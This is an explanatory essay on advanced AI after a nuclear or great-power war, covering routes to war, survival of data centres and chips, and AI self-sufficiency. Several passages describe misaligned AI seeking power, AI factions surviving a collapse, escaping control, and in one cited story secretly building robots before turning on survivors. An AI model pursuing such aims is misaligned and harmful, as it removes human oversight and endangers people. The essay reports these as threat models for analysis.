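# Advanced AI in a World After Nuclear or Great-Power War

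## What is a post-war world with advanced AI, and how might it come about?

A post-war world with advanced AI is one in which a large war has ended the old distribution of power, and AI systems that can do most skilled intellectual work take part in what follows. The war is between great powers, the strongest states, whether or not they use nuclear weapons. The post-war order is the new distribution of power and the rules that maintain it. Governments negotiated such orders among themselves after 1815, 1919 and 1945. With advanced AI, machines might do much of the planning, research and fighting for the surviving states, or might pursue aims that no government chose.

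Hardly anyone has written about the subject as a whole. Most of the literature on AI and war is about how a war might start, so any conclusions about the aftermath usually have to be inferred from it.

### Basic terms

Nuclear winter means years of cold and failed harvests caused by soot from cities that burned in a nuclear war. Civilisational collapse means the loss of industry, trade and central government over most of the world. Nuclear winter could lead to collapse, but neither term means human extinction. A second-strike capability is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. When two rivals both have it, neither can gain by striking first, a situation known since the Cold War as mutually assured destruction.

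Advanced AI is AI that does most skilled intellectual work, including planning and research, at least as well as people do. Most writers call it "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, but they disagree about how capable it must be. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), a report of a workshop with Canadian officials, defines it as AI at human level in most or all relevant abilities. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect it to come soon after AGI, because whoever has one human-level system can run many copies of it in parallel, faster than people work.

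An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. A misaligned system may seek power even if it is not hostile, because control over resources helps with almost any aim. AI is self-sufficient if it can use the machines it controls to power, repair and replace its own hardware without human labour. An AI-armed bloc is a state or alliance whose military and economic power rests on AI it commands. An AI faction is a group of AI systems that acts together for aims of its own.

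The best systems of October 2026 can work alone for long stretches, but they are far from self-sufficient. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates each system by the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have a system that handles well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. More than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026). These systems also run on hardware that people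 make, power and repair. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a supply chain in which American firms such as NVIDIA work with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in Korea and ASML in the Netherlands, and data centres need large and visible supplies of electricity. Robots would have to replace the people who do the physical work in that chain, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

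### Sorting the possible worlds

Post-war worlds differ most in how much the war destroyed, what AI could do when the war began, and who controls the AI that survives. A conventional war may wreck whole regions but leave national governments running. Limited nuclear use might destroy some bases and a few cities. A full exchange would burn many cities and may bring nuclear winter. The level of damage also affects which AI abilities matter. The ability to manage without human technicians and existing power stations matters little if they survive, but after a collapse it matters more than almost any other, because even a superintelligence cannot run without electricity.

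Existing schemes cover part of this ground. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cross five paths of AI progress with two levels of human control and three numbers of leading actors, which gives 30 combinations. They then pick out a few, among them "hypercompetition" between two or more controllable superintelligences, "hyperpower" in the hands of one actor, and rogue superintelligence. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) presents eight futures, including a "Cold War 2" in which scattered development strengthens America's rivals and a "New '90s" in which centralised development strengthens the United States. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat global conflict as a danger or as an outside shock. To use their scheme for a post-war world, one has to add the damage as a starting condition. Five combinations then stand for most of the range:

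| Case | The war | AI when the war began | Who commands it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed truce | The United States and China fight over Taiwan for a year without nuclear weapons | Advanced, dependent on human technicians | Two states, each at the head of an AI-armed bloc |
| Interrupted race | Two nuclear powers destroy some of each other's bases and ports, then stop | About the level of late 2026 | Several states, each able to resume development |
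| Victor's monopoly | A state attacks its rival's data centres, fails, and sues for peace after a few nuclear detonations | Close to superintelligence, and the winner completes it | One state |
| Dark data centres | A full exchange, nuclear winter and collapse | Advanced, but not self-sufficient | Nobody, because nothing powers it |
| Machine heirs | A full exchange, nuclear winter and collapse | Self-sufficient and misaligned | No human: one or more AI factions act for themselves |

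The boundaries between these scenarios are blurry. An armed truce could become a victor's monopoly within a few years if one bloc rebuilt its chip plants much sooner than the other. Such a monopoly would risk lock-in, in which a regime or a set of values becomes practically impossible to reverse.

### Three orders of events

War may come before advanced AI exists, and over something else. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list a global catastrophe among the few things that could stall AI progress until 2030. But a stall would not erase what people already know. In a footnote to *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written on the risks of rapid AI progress, says a nuclear war would likely leave a great many people alive and most technology intact, and that the surviving powers would likely be more fearful, more hostile and in a greater hurry to get powerful AI. He gives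 little argument for this, but the footnote is one of the few places in this literature that directly discuss AI after a war.

The second possibility is a war over who gets advanced AI first, though it may be hard to distinguish from a war over an older dispute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) holds that an AI race would sharpen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. Conversely, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, observes in Kreps and colleagues that either side in a war over Taiwan might strike the other's AI industry simply to weaken it. The AI industry could therefore be a target in a war that had other causes.

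AI itself might also wage or start the war, in one of two quite different ways. Automated systems on both sides might do what their owners built them to do and escalate faster than anyone can stop them, or a misaligned AI might begin a war on purpose. Cotton-Barratt mentions the deliberate version but sets it aside because its mechanisms have little in common with those that drive states to fight. Mueller thinks that AI is unlikely to seize military forces on a large scale and start wars, at least in the near term. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* agrees. These judgements are about the near term, so they do not really conflict with the machine heirs scenario, which needs AI far beyond what exists now.

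The timing of the war largely determines what the survivors inherit. If it comes early, they have AI systems like those of 2026. A war over advanced AI leaves at least one state close to building it, unless the fighting destroys that state's machines. If AI itself wages the war, it must already have controlled weapons, and perhaps factories.

### From competition to war

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to resist calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, though the competition may include an arms race in military uses. This distinction is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is much harder for a government to tell whether a rival's new data centre will be used for hospitals or military targeting than to count the rival's missiles.

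In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt describes two ways war could come about. In "fundamental instability", no peaceful arrangement exists that everyone has an interest in keeping. In "failure to navigate", such an arrangement exists, but leaders miss it through error, pride or private ambition. He builds on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why states fight when war is wasteful and some bargain would leave both sides better off. Fearon's main answers are commitment problems, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one cannot be trusted to keep it later, and private information that each side has reason to misrepresent. Rapid AI progress makes both problems worse, because it can shift power so far that no one could punish a broken promise, and because it creates more technical secrets. One reader of the paper on the forum LessWrong objected to counting leaders'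 self-interest as an "irrational" cause of war. The objection is fair, because a dictator who expects AI to free him from needing generals or voters may be acting rationally in his own interest.

#### Preventive attack

The most discussed route begins when a state concludes that its rival will soon have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. The leading state may promise restraint, but both sides know that nobody could hold it to that promise once it had the advantage. The state that is behind therefore weighs a war now, which it might survive as a power, against a peace in which it expects to be at its rival's mercy. If it chooses war, it may start with cyberattacks, sabotage or the assassination of researchers, then move on to missile strikes against data centres, chip plants or power stations. The victim retaliates, and the war escalates as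 other wars do. Mueller notes that a state which already has advanced AI might also attack, to keep its lead.

He argues that for this to happen, AI must give leaders a motive to attack, and deterrence must then fail. Most writing concentrates on the motive, but leaders may not have one. A Chinese government, for example, might prefer to let American firms do the expensive pioneering work, then steal the results and put them to better use. In that case, bombing those firms would be foolish.

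The advantage from advanced AI may also be smaller than feared. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. They find it plausible that level 30 would dominate level 15, but much less clear that it would dominate level 29. A fifteen-level lead is hard to build while rivals can steal models. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail.

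These are good reasons to doubt that a preventive war would be wise, but they give less reason to doubt that one could happen, because governments act on what they believe about their rivals. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) therefore address that belief. Their strategy, "AGI Rideout", would make a country's AI industry and defences resilient enough that it would not need to win the race or fear losing it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the same fear from the leader's side and suggests that making a rival more confident that it will not be trampled might be enough to keep it from attacking. Authors differ enormously on how likely preventive war is.

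#### AI that threatens nuclear forces

The second route is that AI might weaken a state's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that better analysis of intelligence could reveal where submarines and missiles are, and that fast autonomous weapons could knock out command posts or the nuclear weapons themselves. A state that fears losing its arsenal this way keeps its forces ready to launch at shorter notice and takes ambiguous warnings more seriously.

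A simple model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why the odds of a disarming strike matter so much. Let V be what a state gains if its first strike succeeds, D the damage it suffers if the strike fails, I the up-front cost, and π the chance of success. If waiting simply preserves the status quo, at a value of about zero, striking pays only when

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

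As an illustration, if I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must be worth more than 910 when the chance of success, π, is 10 per cent, more than 102 when it is 50 per cent, and more than about 12 when it is 90 per cent. AI that finds submarines lowers this threshold by raising π.

The model then treats the AI race as worse than the nuclear standoff because it assumes that the winner dominates in every domain and leaves the loser no second strike. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, rejects that assumption. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right at once, against submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores, and nobody could test it beforehand. The defender also has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, randomised movements, communications cut off from outside networks, and even warheads smuggled into the attacker's country in advance. He concludes that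 AI will not undo the nuclear revolution unless it makes possible something like mass mind control.

Fearon has the stronger argument on whether a leader could ever be confident that a first strike would prevent retaliation. But his argument is about well-prepared arsenals. He concedes that AI could weaken existing ones for a while, that the arms race to restore them would be dangerous, and that each side's fear of the other's first strike could matter in a severe crisis. The remaining danger is smaller and concentrated in the months or years after one side's detection has improved and before the other's countermeasures are ready.

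#### Faster and automated decisions

Brundage calls the third route a "flash war", after the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs drove stock prices down within minutes. One side's automated system classifies a movement as an attack and responds, and the other side's system responds in turn. By the time political leaders understand what has happened, people are dead and both publics want retaliation. Hotlines help only if someone has time to use them. This can happen even with people in the loop, because an officer who has two minutes to decide and a confident recommendation on the screen may approve whatever it says.

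Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an adversary might manipulate the AI that advises a government, and they cite 2024 experiments in which language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation. The experiments show that such tendencies can arise, but the models are long out of date, so we can infer little from them about how current systems behave.

Mueller's reply, which appears in a footnote in Kreps and colleagues, is that wars do not start by accident and that the historical evidence for this is strong. This is a serious objection, but the evidence comes from crises in which people made every important decision and usually had days to make it. Brundage worries about losing those conditions. The more decisions militaries hand over to AI, the weaker Mueller's objection becomes, and competition gives each military a reason to hand over slightly more than its rival.

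### How AI might lower the risk

Sarah Kreps, whose chapter opens the debate in Kreps and colleagues, argues, contrary to the usual argument, that the dangerous time is the uncertain period before advanced AI arrives. A quick, visible arrival would then be safer than a slow, secret one. Rivals blunder into crises because they misread each other's abilities and limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once advanced AI exists, governments could use it to work out how a rival would interpret a blockade, or what sanctions would do to their own economies. If both sides ran comparable simulations, their expectations would begin to converge.

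Kreps assumes that governments are moderately open, enough to follow each other's progress through published tests and the scale of their computing. She grants that the more open side may lose out if the other hides its work. The argument also has a gap, because better forecasts correct misunderstandings, but a state can start a preventive war without misunderstanding anything. A state that correctly foresees its own subjection has more reason to attack than one that is confused about what is coming.

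A way to make promises binding would help there. Cotton-Barratt suggests appointing AI systems that both sides understand and trust as judges of a treaty, and giving them enough authority to enforce it. AI inspectors might also ease the problem of private information by confirming how far a rival's programme has got without revealing how it works. He admits that the world is a long way from trusting such systems. Brundage's proposals require less trust in AI. Advanced chips come from a few expensive plants, and each chip can do a limited number of calculations per second, so inspectors could in principle account for most of a country's computing power and reduce the share whose use is unexplained.

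*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, rates the danger of war under four policies. It judges the danger to be low under a verified halt, moderate under light regulation of private firms, and high under either an American national project or a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI. Kreps would dispute the premise that slower is safer. Cotton-Barratt's position is between the two. He would welcome a lasting slowdown, but thinks a temporary pause could backfire if some states kept working in secret or if progress surged afterwards. He also expects the risk of war to rise before anyone has AI tools for inspection and negotiation that rivals trust, so he wants developers to build those tools early.

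## Would the machines that AI runs on, and the industry that makes them, survive the war?

Most of the world's AI chips would probably survive a war short of a full nuclear exchange, and many would survive even that. It is much less certain that anyone could run them, because they need constant electricity, cooling and repair, and only a few firms can make new ones. The evidence comes from engineers' logs of supercomputer failures, a study of nuclear electromagnetic pulses as a weapon against rogue AI, and the 2026 strikes on data centres in the Persian Gulf. Almost none of it comes from research on AI after a war.

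### What a running system needs

AI models do most of their calculations on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple operations at once. A typical server holds eight GPUs, each with its own fast memory, and a large data centre links thousands of servers through an internal network. The data centre also needs power, cooling, an external network connection, spare parts and technicians.

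A data centre can run for weeks without spare parts but only minutes without power or cooling. In *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability*, Bode, King and colleagues describe a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with about 27,000 nodes, or linked computers. Each cabinet had a single blower, and when it failed the cabinet switched off almost at once to avoid overheating. The machine had no backup power, and power supply faults shut down the whole machine 15 times in eight years, ten times because of the weather. Commercial data centres usually have backup generators, but these need fuel deliveries.

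AI hardware currently depends on staff to keep it running. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,168 GPUs in Delta, another Illinois system, for 855 days. The average node was available 99.5 per cent of the time, but this required engineers, because some errors cleared only when someone reset a GPU or rebooted a node. One such recovery took 23 hours, and one memory error persisted for 17 days because nobody was watching closely enough to order a reset. Without technicians, faults like these would accumulate and machines with sound chips would drop out of use, unless AI could do the repairs itself.

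How much of this has to survive depends on what people want to do with it. Training a new frontier model is the most demanding task, because thousands of GPUs must work in step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of building those models, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and notes that a single GPU failure may force the whole job to restart. Running a finished model is much easier. Even a large one needs only a few servers, so a half-wrecked data centre that could no longer train a new model could still run many copies of an existing one.

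A small model needs even less. One with eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about four gigabytes at four bits per parameter. It fits on a good laptop, needs no network, and can run on power from a solar panel. Such a model is far weaker than a frontier system, but huge numbers of laptops could hold a copy. No attacker could find them all, so some AI of this kind would almost certainly survive any war that left people alive.

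### The strikes on Gulf data centres

Data centres came under deliberate air attack in 2026, apparently for the first time. On 1 March, just after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to put out fires caused more damage. AWS immediately warned that recovery would be slow, Bloomberg reported in *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

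AWS divides each of its regions into at least three separate zones, all within 100 kilometres of one another, so that the others can take over if one fails. An IT professor quoted in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) said that losing one data centre hardly matters in such a system, but losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity for the work. The attack went further and took two of the three UAE zones offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

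Bahrain fared worse, because the loss of a second zone in April took AWS's whole region there offline. Iran hit an AWS site in Bahrain again with missiles in July. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) counted at least five data centres in the Gulf that Iran or the United States had attacked by early August, one of them Iranian. In September AWS admitted that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, as Help Net Security reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Most customers had already moved, many by restoring backups.

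A trained AI model is a file, so its survival would depend on where copies were kept. A model with copies on several continents would survive the destruction of any building it ran in. A model might be lost if its developer, fearing theft, kept every copy in a few guarded places. Openly published models could therefore survive a war more easily than the best secret ones.

More than seven months after the strikes, construction was continuing on over $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf without broad stoppages, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The UAE was considering spreading a planned five-gigawatt campus across the country instead of building it on one 26-square-kilometre site. Owners can also add jamming equipment, nets to catch drones or missile defences, or build underground, but each of these makes the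 computing more expensive. Some insurers had become unwilling to cover the risk. In a sign of hesitation behind the public confidence, OpenAI, which was supposed to take a fifth of the UAE campus, had still not signed a lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

This offers little reassurance about a great-power war. Iran did lasting damage with cheap drones, and it did not need to hit the server halls. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that the cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines around a data centre are exposed, and that hitting any of them can be enough to disable it. The United States, China and Russia could attack far more sites with far better weapons. Customers who fled Bahrain could also move to data centres elsewhere. The Middle East held only about 3 per cent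 of the world's working data-centre capacity, according to newmoney's *Πώς ο πόλεμος στο Ιράν αλλάζει τον χάρτη των ΑΙ επενδύσεων*, so the rest of the world could absorb the load. A war that reached the main American and Chinese sites would leave much less capacity to fall back on.

### The pulse from a high-altitude nuclear burst

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground can do great damage to a country even if its blast harms nobody. Its gamma rays knock electrons loose from molecules in the upper air, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off a powerful radio pulse. The pulse creates a voltage in any metal it crosses, from a power line to the tracks on a circuit board.

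The most useful source on AI hardware is Michael Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), which examines whether the United States could use such bursts to stop an AI that had escaped control. Vermeer does not discuss a war between states, but the physics is the same. He separates the pulse into three parts. E1 is very fast and intense, and is the main threat to electronics. E2 resembles lightning. E3 is slower and lasts longer, and can cause catastrophic damage to power transmission.

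The standard assumption is that E1 peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, and above a certain size a bigger bomb does not raise the peak much. A field of that strength would induce about 500 volts in a piece of metal one centimetre long (50,000 × 0.01), which can be enough to destroy a small component. Longer wires pick up more. A windowless building clad in metal weakens the field tenfold, which would reduce the voltage in the same piece of metal to about 50 volts. Concrete and masonry give less protection, but still a significant amount. Many large data centres are windowless buildings with metal or concrete walls, so they already have some incidental shielding.

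Distance protects them too. A weapon must explode below about 100 kilometres to produce the peak field on the ground. The pulse then covers more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of South Korea, gets more than three-quarters of it. Vermeer estimates from this that covering the contiguous United States with fields that strong would take 50 to 100 bursts, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The bursts would have to be spaced out, because each one ionises the air and weakens the next pulse until the air recovers.

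Given these numbers, a pulse that wipes out every computer on Earth is very unlikely. The risk to a few hundred important buildings is harder to dismiss, since Vermeer assumes a nuclear power could find enough weapons to aim at all of a nation's data centres. Whether the machines inside would fail is highly uncertain, and he sees no practical way to find out short of setting off a real pulse. The result would depend on the shielding, the length and direction of the cables, surge protection, and whether the equipment was switched on.

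He thinks the pulse might damage the grid more than the computers. Power lines run for hundreds of kilometres in the open, and manufacturers build the largest transformers to order. The most likely outcome of a pulse is therefore a data centre full of working or repairable chips with no electricity. CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions* adds that radiation from such bursts can damage or destroy satellites, which would cut some of the links between the sites that still had power.

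### What each level of war would leave

Nobody seems to have estimated how much damage different levels of war would do to AI hardware. The entries below are inferences from the Gulf strikes, Vermeer's figures and the supercomputer records, and the last column is the most speculative.

| Need | Conventional war over Taiwan | Limited nuclear exchange | Full exchange and collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
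| Installed chips | Nearly all survive outside the war zone | Most survive away from the blasts; pulse damage is uncertain | Many survive outside the burned cities, but stand idle |
| Power | Fails near the fighting | May fail across whole regions after a high-altitude burst | Fails nearly everywhere, apart from some dams, solar panels and generators |
| Cooling | Fails where strikes hit the chillers | Fails wherever the power does | Fails with the power |
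| Networks | Lose some undersea cables, but most routes survive | Lose satellites and many regional links | Break up into local fragments |
| Spare parts | Run short, because Taiwan's plants stop | Run short for years as trade breaks down | Come only from other dead machines |
| Staff | Remain, apart from those who join the armed forces | Remain in most places, but may leave the target areas | Have to find food first |

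The internet is sturdier than its reliance on individual cables suggests. Kahn notes that 17 undersea cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data between Europe, Asia and Africa, so a war there could cause serious trouble. But Vermeer concluded that a government trying to shut down the internet would probably not fully succeed, because the network has so many alternative routes. Even a data centre cut off from the wider network can still serve people nearby.

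The last column may not apply equally everywhere. A full exchange between northern powers might leave data centres in Brazil or Australia with working power stations but no suppliers. These data centres would go dark like those described earlier, but slowly, as their parts wore out.

### How long a stock of chips would last

If the same share of chips fails every year and nobody replaces them, the share left after t years is

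(1 − r)^t

where r is the yearly rate of loss. At 5 per cent a year, 60 per cent of the chips still work after ten years. At 10 per cent, 35 per cent do. These two rates are only illustrations, but the records from real machines lie mostly below them.

Blue Waters is the most encouraging case. In more than eight years its operators replaced 123 of its 4,228 GPUs, or about 0.4 per cent a year. At that rate, 96 per cent would remain after a decade. Titan, a sister machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, fared worse, and engineers had to rework its 18,688 GPUs in three rounds. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 years of their combined running time. The software engineer Sean Goedecke discusses the resulting survival curves in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. In the best-cooled section of each cabinet,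 more than 90 per cent of the GPUs nearest the cold air were still working after six years, compared with just over 60 per cent of those at the top of the section.

Modern AI chips draw more power than these, so their failure records matter more, but nobody has yet run them for ten years. The Llama 3 training run gives a rough upper estimate of their failure rate. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the run used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 interruptions in 54 days, 30.1 per cent of them due to the GPUs and 17.2 per cent to their memory. If each of those roughly 198 faults had meant a dead chip, the loss would have been about 8 per cent a year. A later run on 32,000 GPUs had a lower fault rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, about 30 per cent of them due to faulty GPU processors or memory. With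 eight GPUs to a server, that is roughly 3 per cent of the GPUs a year on the same assumption.

| Basis of the rate | Loss per year | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Waters, GPUs replaced | 0.4% | 96% |
| Titan, best-cooled positions | under 2% | over 80% |
| Later training run, if every fault killed a chip | 3% | about 72% |
| Illustration | 5% | 60% |
| Llama 3, if every fault killed a chip | 8% | about 43% |
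| Titan, top of the best-cooled section | up to 8% | at least 43% |
| Illustration | 10% | 35% |

The two training rates probably overstate how often chips fail permanently, because many faults don't destroy the chip. At Blue Waters, only about a third of GPU faults required a replacement, and a reboot fixed the rest. The popular claim that GPUs last three years at most under heavy use also seems poorly supported. Goedecke traced it to an anonymous Google employee quoted on social media by an anonymous investor. Google has claimed that some of its AI chips were still running at full load after eight years.

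A post-war stock would, however, have problems that these records do not cover. Chips fail more often as they age, and GPU faults on Blue Waters rose in the later years. All these machines also had steady power, cold air and staff. The gap between 90 and 60 per cent within one section of Titan suggests how much cooling alone can matter. None of the figures cover servers left without power for several winters in a leaking building.

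The other parts of the machine may fail before the chips. The Blue Waters supercomputer stayed in use after its components went out of production, and its operators kept it running with whole racks that other customers had retired. When they could no longer buy two-terabyte disks, they installed eight-terabyte ones and left the extra space unused. Survivors could do much the same for years, using parts from broken servers to repair others, if they had people who knew how.

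### Who could make new chips

The supply chain described earlier has very few suppliers at its most advanced steps. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC uses them to make most of the world's leading AI processors, largely in Taiwan, though it has begun advanced production in Arizona. Three firms, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside each processor. This memory caused more interruptions than anything else in the later training run, so the part most likely to need replacing is made mostly near the likely battlefield.

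A war over Taiwan could stop chip production even if no missile hit a plant. Chip-making needs steady electricity, very pure chemicals, and regular visits from the engineers who service the machines, many of whom come from abroad. A blockade would cut off most of that. If the war destroyed the plants, the countries that still had industry would need equipment from ASML and a few other suppliers to rebuild them, and those suppliers would need to be able to get their own parts. Rebuilding would take years even in a conventional war, and after a collapse the time would depend on how quickly industry as a whole recovered.

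Data centres are spread more widely than chip plants, but their owners are putting more and more computing on single sites. Figures from newmoney imply that the world had roughly 50 gigawatts of working data-centre capacity of all kinds in 2026. The planned UAE campus would have five gigawatts, about a tenth of that. The UAE is understandably considering breaking it up. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told EnterpriseAM that data centres appear on Google Maps and are hard to protect against drones.

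### Would war slow AI, move it or speed it up?

Many people assume that a world war would at least delay advanced AI. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, an online forum post, describes a scenario in which wars over Ukraine and Iran merge with one over Taiwan. A commenter on the post argues that the war would hold back AI long before anyone used nuclear weapons against cities, because a break in trade between the United States and China would cripple both economies, and electromagnetic pulse weapons or cyberattacks on the power grids would damage them further.

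The hardware evidence suggests that AI progress would slow if chip production stopped, far more because of lost growth than because of lost chips. A developer that planned to double its stock of chips every year for five years would expect to end with 32 times as many as it started with. If deliveries stopped and 5 per cent of its chips failed each year, it would instead have 77 per cent of its original stock, about one forty-first of what it had planned. It could still run its existing models and make progress by finding better methods, but it could not keep making its training runs larger. The war over Iran shows, however, that most building work can continue as planned during a serious regional war when the chip plants are far away. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz caused some of the delays to Gulf projects.

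The forum post focuses more on who would lead in AI after the war. It describes a war that leaves Taiwan under Chinese control and bursts an American investment bubble in AI, while China's AI industry becomes the strongest in the world by 2030 or sooner. The post's title refers to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which the American company OpenBrain stays slightly ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In one of its endings, OpenBrain uses that lead to slow down and make its AI safe. A second commenter points out that if the United States lost its supply of chips from Taiwan, China might roughly match American computing power. Neither company would then have "a lead to burn", and if their AI turned out to be misaligned, neither could stop without letting the other get ahead.

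This is a plausible danger, but parity would probably take longer than the comment suggests. The United States would still have the chips already in its data centres if Taiwan were lost. As an invented example, if the United States began with five times China's computing power, lost 5 per cent a year and could replace none of it, while China's stock grew by 30 per cent a year, the two would be level after about five years. Strikes on American data centres would bring parity sooner. But China would have trouble growing that fast, because capturing TSMC's buildings would not give it ASML's machines, spare parts or engineers. Much would depend on whether China could make enough advanced chips at home by then, and the evidence here does not settle that.

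The Gulf offers a small test of whether war moves AI to other places. AWS customers moved their data elsewhere, and Egyptian companies committed $400 million to win data-centre business from the Gulf. But far more money stayed, and in September Microsoft announced over $10 billion of new and existing technology investment in the Gulf. Cheap energy, land and government funds still outweighed the risk of drone attacks. A lead in AI may be similarly hard to dislodge unless the war destroys the resources it depends on.

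The third view is that war speeds up military AI because governments stop worrying about cost and become less cautious. Kahn cites several reports that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. He also says the Pentagon runs its networks on the same commercial cloud as banks and taxi apps. In July, while the region was still at war, the US government let G42, the Emirati company behind the planned campus, obtain advanced AI chips without export licences. This fits Cotton-Barratt's guess that the powers that survived a nuclear war would be in more of a hurry to build AI, though he was thinking of a far larger war.

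These reports document faster use of AI. A military can put an existing model into service within weeks, but building a much better one takes new chips and usually years. A government cannot buy chips that no factory is making, though it can requisition existing ones. After a war that closed Taiwan's plants, the surviving governments might well take over commercial data centres for military work, and military AI could then keep improving for a while even as total computing power shrank.

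## Could AI systems keep going without people?

If everyone who maintains today's AI walked away, it would stop running within weeks, and probably much sooner. If that changes, an AI might be able to outlast a collapse after a large war, and one that commands machines might no longer have a practical reason to keep the survivors alive.

The hopeful argument is that AI's dependence on human infrastructure protects people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into steps, records a version in which AI cannot yet survive or reproduce without that infrastructure, and superintelligence will probably arrive before that changes. A collapse of civilisation would therefore destroy the AI, while some humans would survive.

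*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tells one of the few postwar stories in which AI becomes self-sufficient first. Two AGI systems govern the survivors of a global conflict and keep them comfortable. The systems secretly build enough robots to run an economy without human labour, then begin to use living things, including people, as building material and fuel. The story isn't evidence of how likely this is, but it shows where the hopeful argument would fail, because the survivors are safe only until robots can do their jobs.

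### The stages of self-sufficiency

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), which considers machine industry in space, argues that dependence on people is a matter of degree, is not permanent, and can shrink as machines take over more of the supply chain. On Earth, that supply chain has roughly five stages. Nobody seems to have surveyed how automated each stage is, so the entries below are rough judgements based on how these industries generally work.

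| Stage | Automation by late 2026 | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Running existing hardware | High: software restarts failed jobs and moves work off faulty servers | Unfamiliar faults, and anything that needs hands |
| Repairing it | Low: software finds many faults, but robots fix few of them | Nearly all physical repairs, from power supplies to leaking pipes |
| Generating power | Mixed: dams and solar farms can run for long periods with few staff | Fuel deliveries, storm damage, failed transformers |
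| Making robots | Partial: robots already weld and assemble in many factories | Setting up production lines, clearing faults, supplying motors and sensors |
| Making chips | High inside the plant, low across the supply chain | Servicing the machines, building new ones, purifying chemicals |

The Blue Waters records illustrate the gap between the first two stages. An AI with the right permissions could have ordered the reboots that cleared most GPU faults, but it could not have installed the new parts that the other faults required.

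AI would not need all five stages to get through a nuclear winter. If it could power and repair its machines, it could run on its existing chips for years, and most famine deaths would probably occur in that time. It would eventually run out of hardware, but it could outlast many people. The winter would still reduce its power supply if it relied on solar panels, because soot would block sunlight from them as well as from crops.

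A hostile AI might not have to build its own robots. In its work on the convergence of robotics and advanced AI, RAND warns that a software update might be enough to make millions of robots already in use serve such an AI. That would be a serious danger in a working economy, but the robots would be less useful to the AI in a ruined one, because a robot built to move boxes around a warehouse cannot replace a high-voltage transformer.

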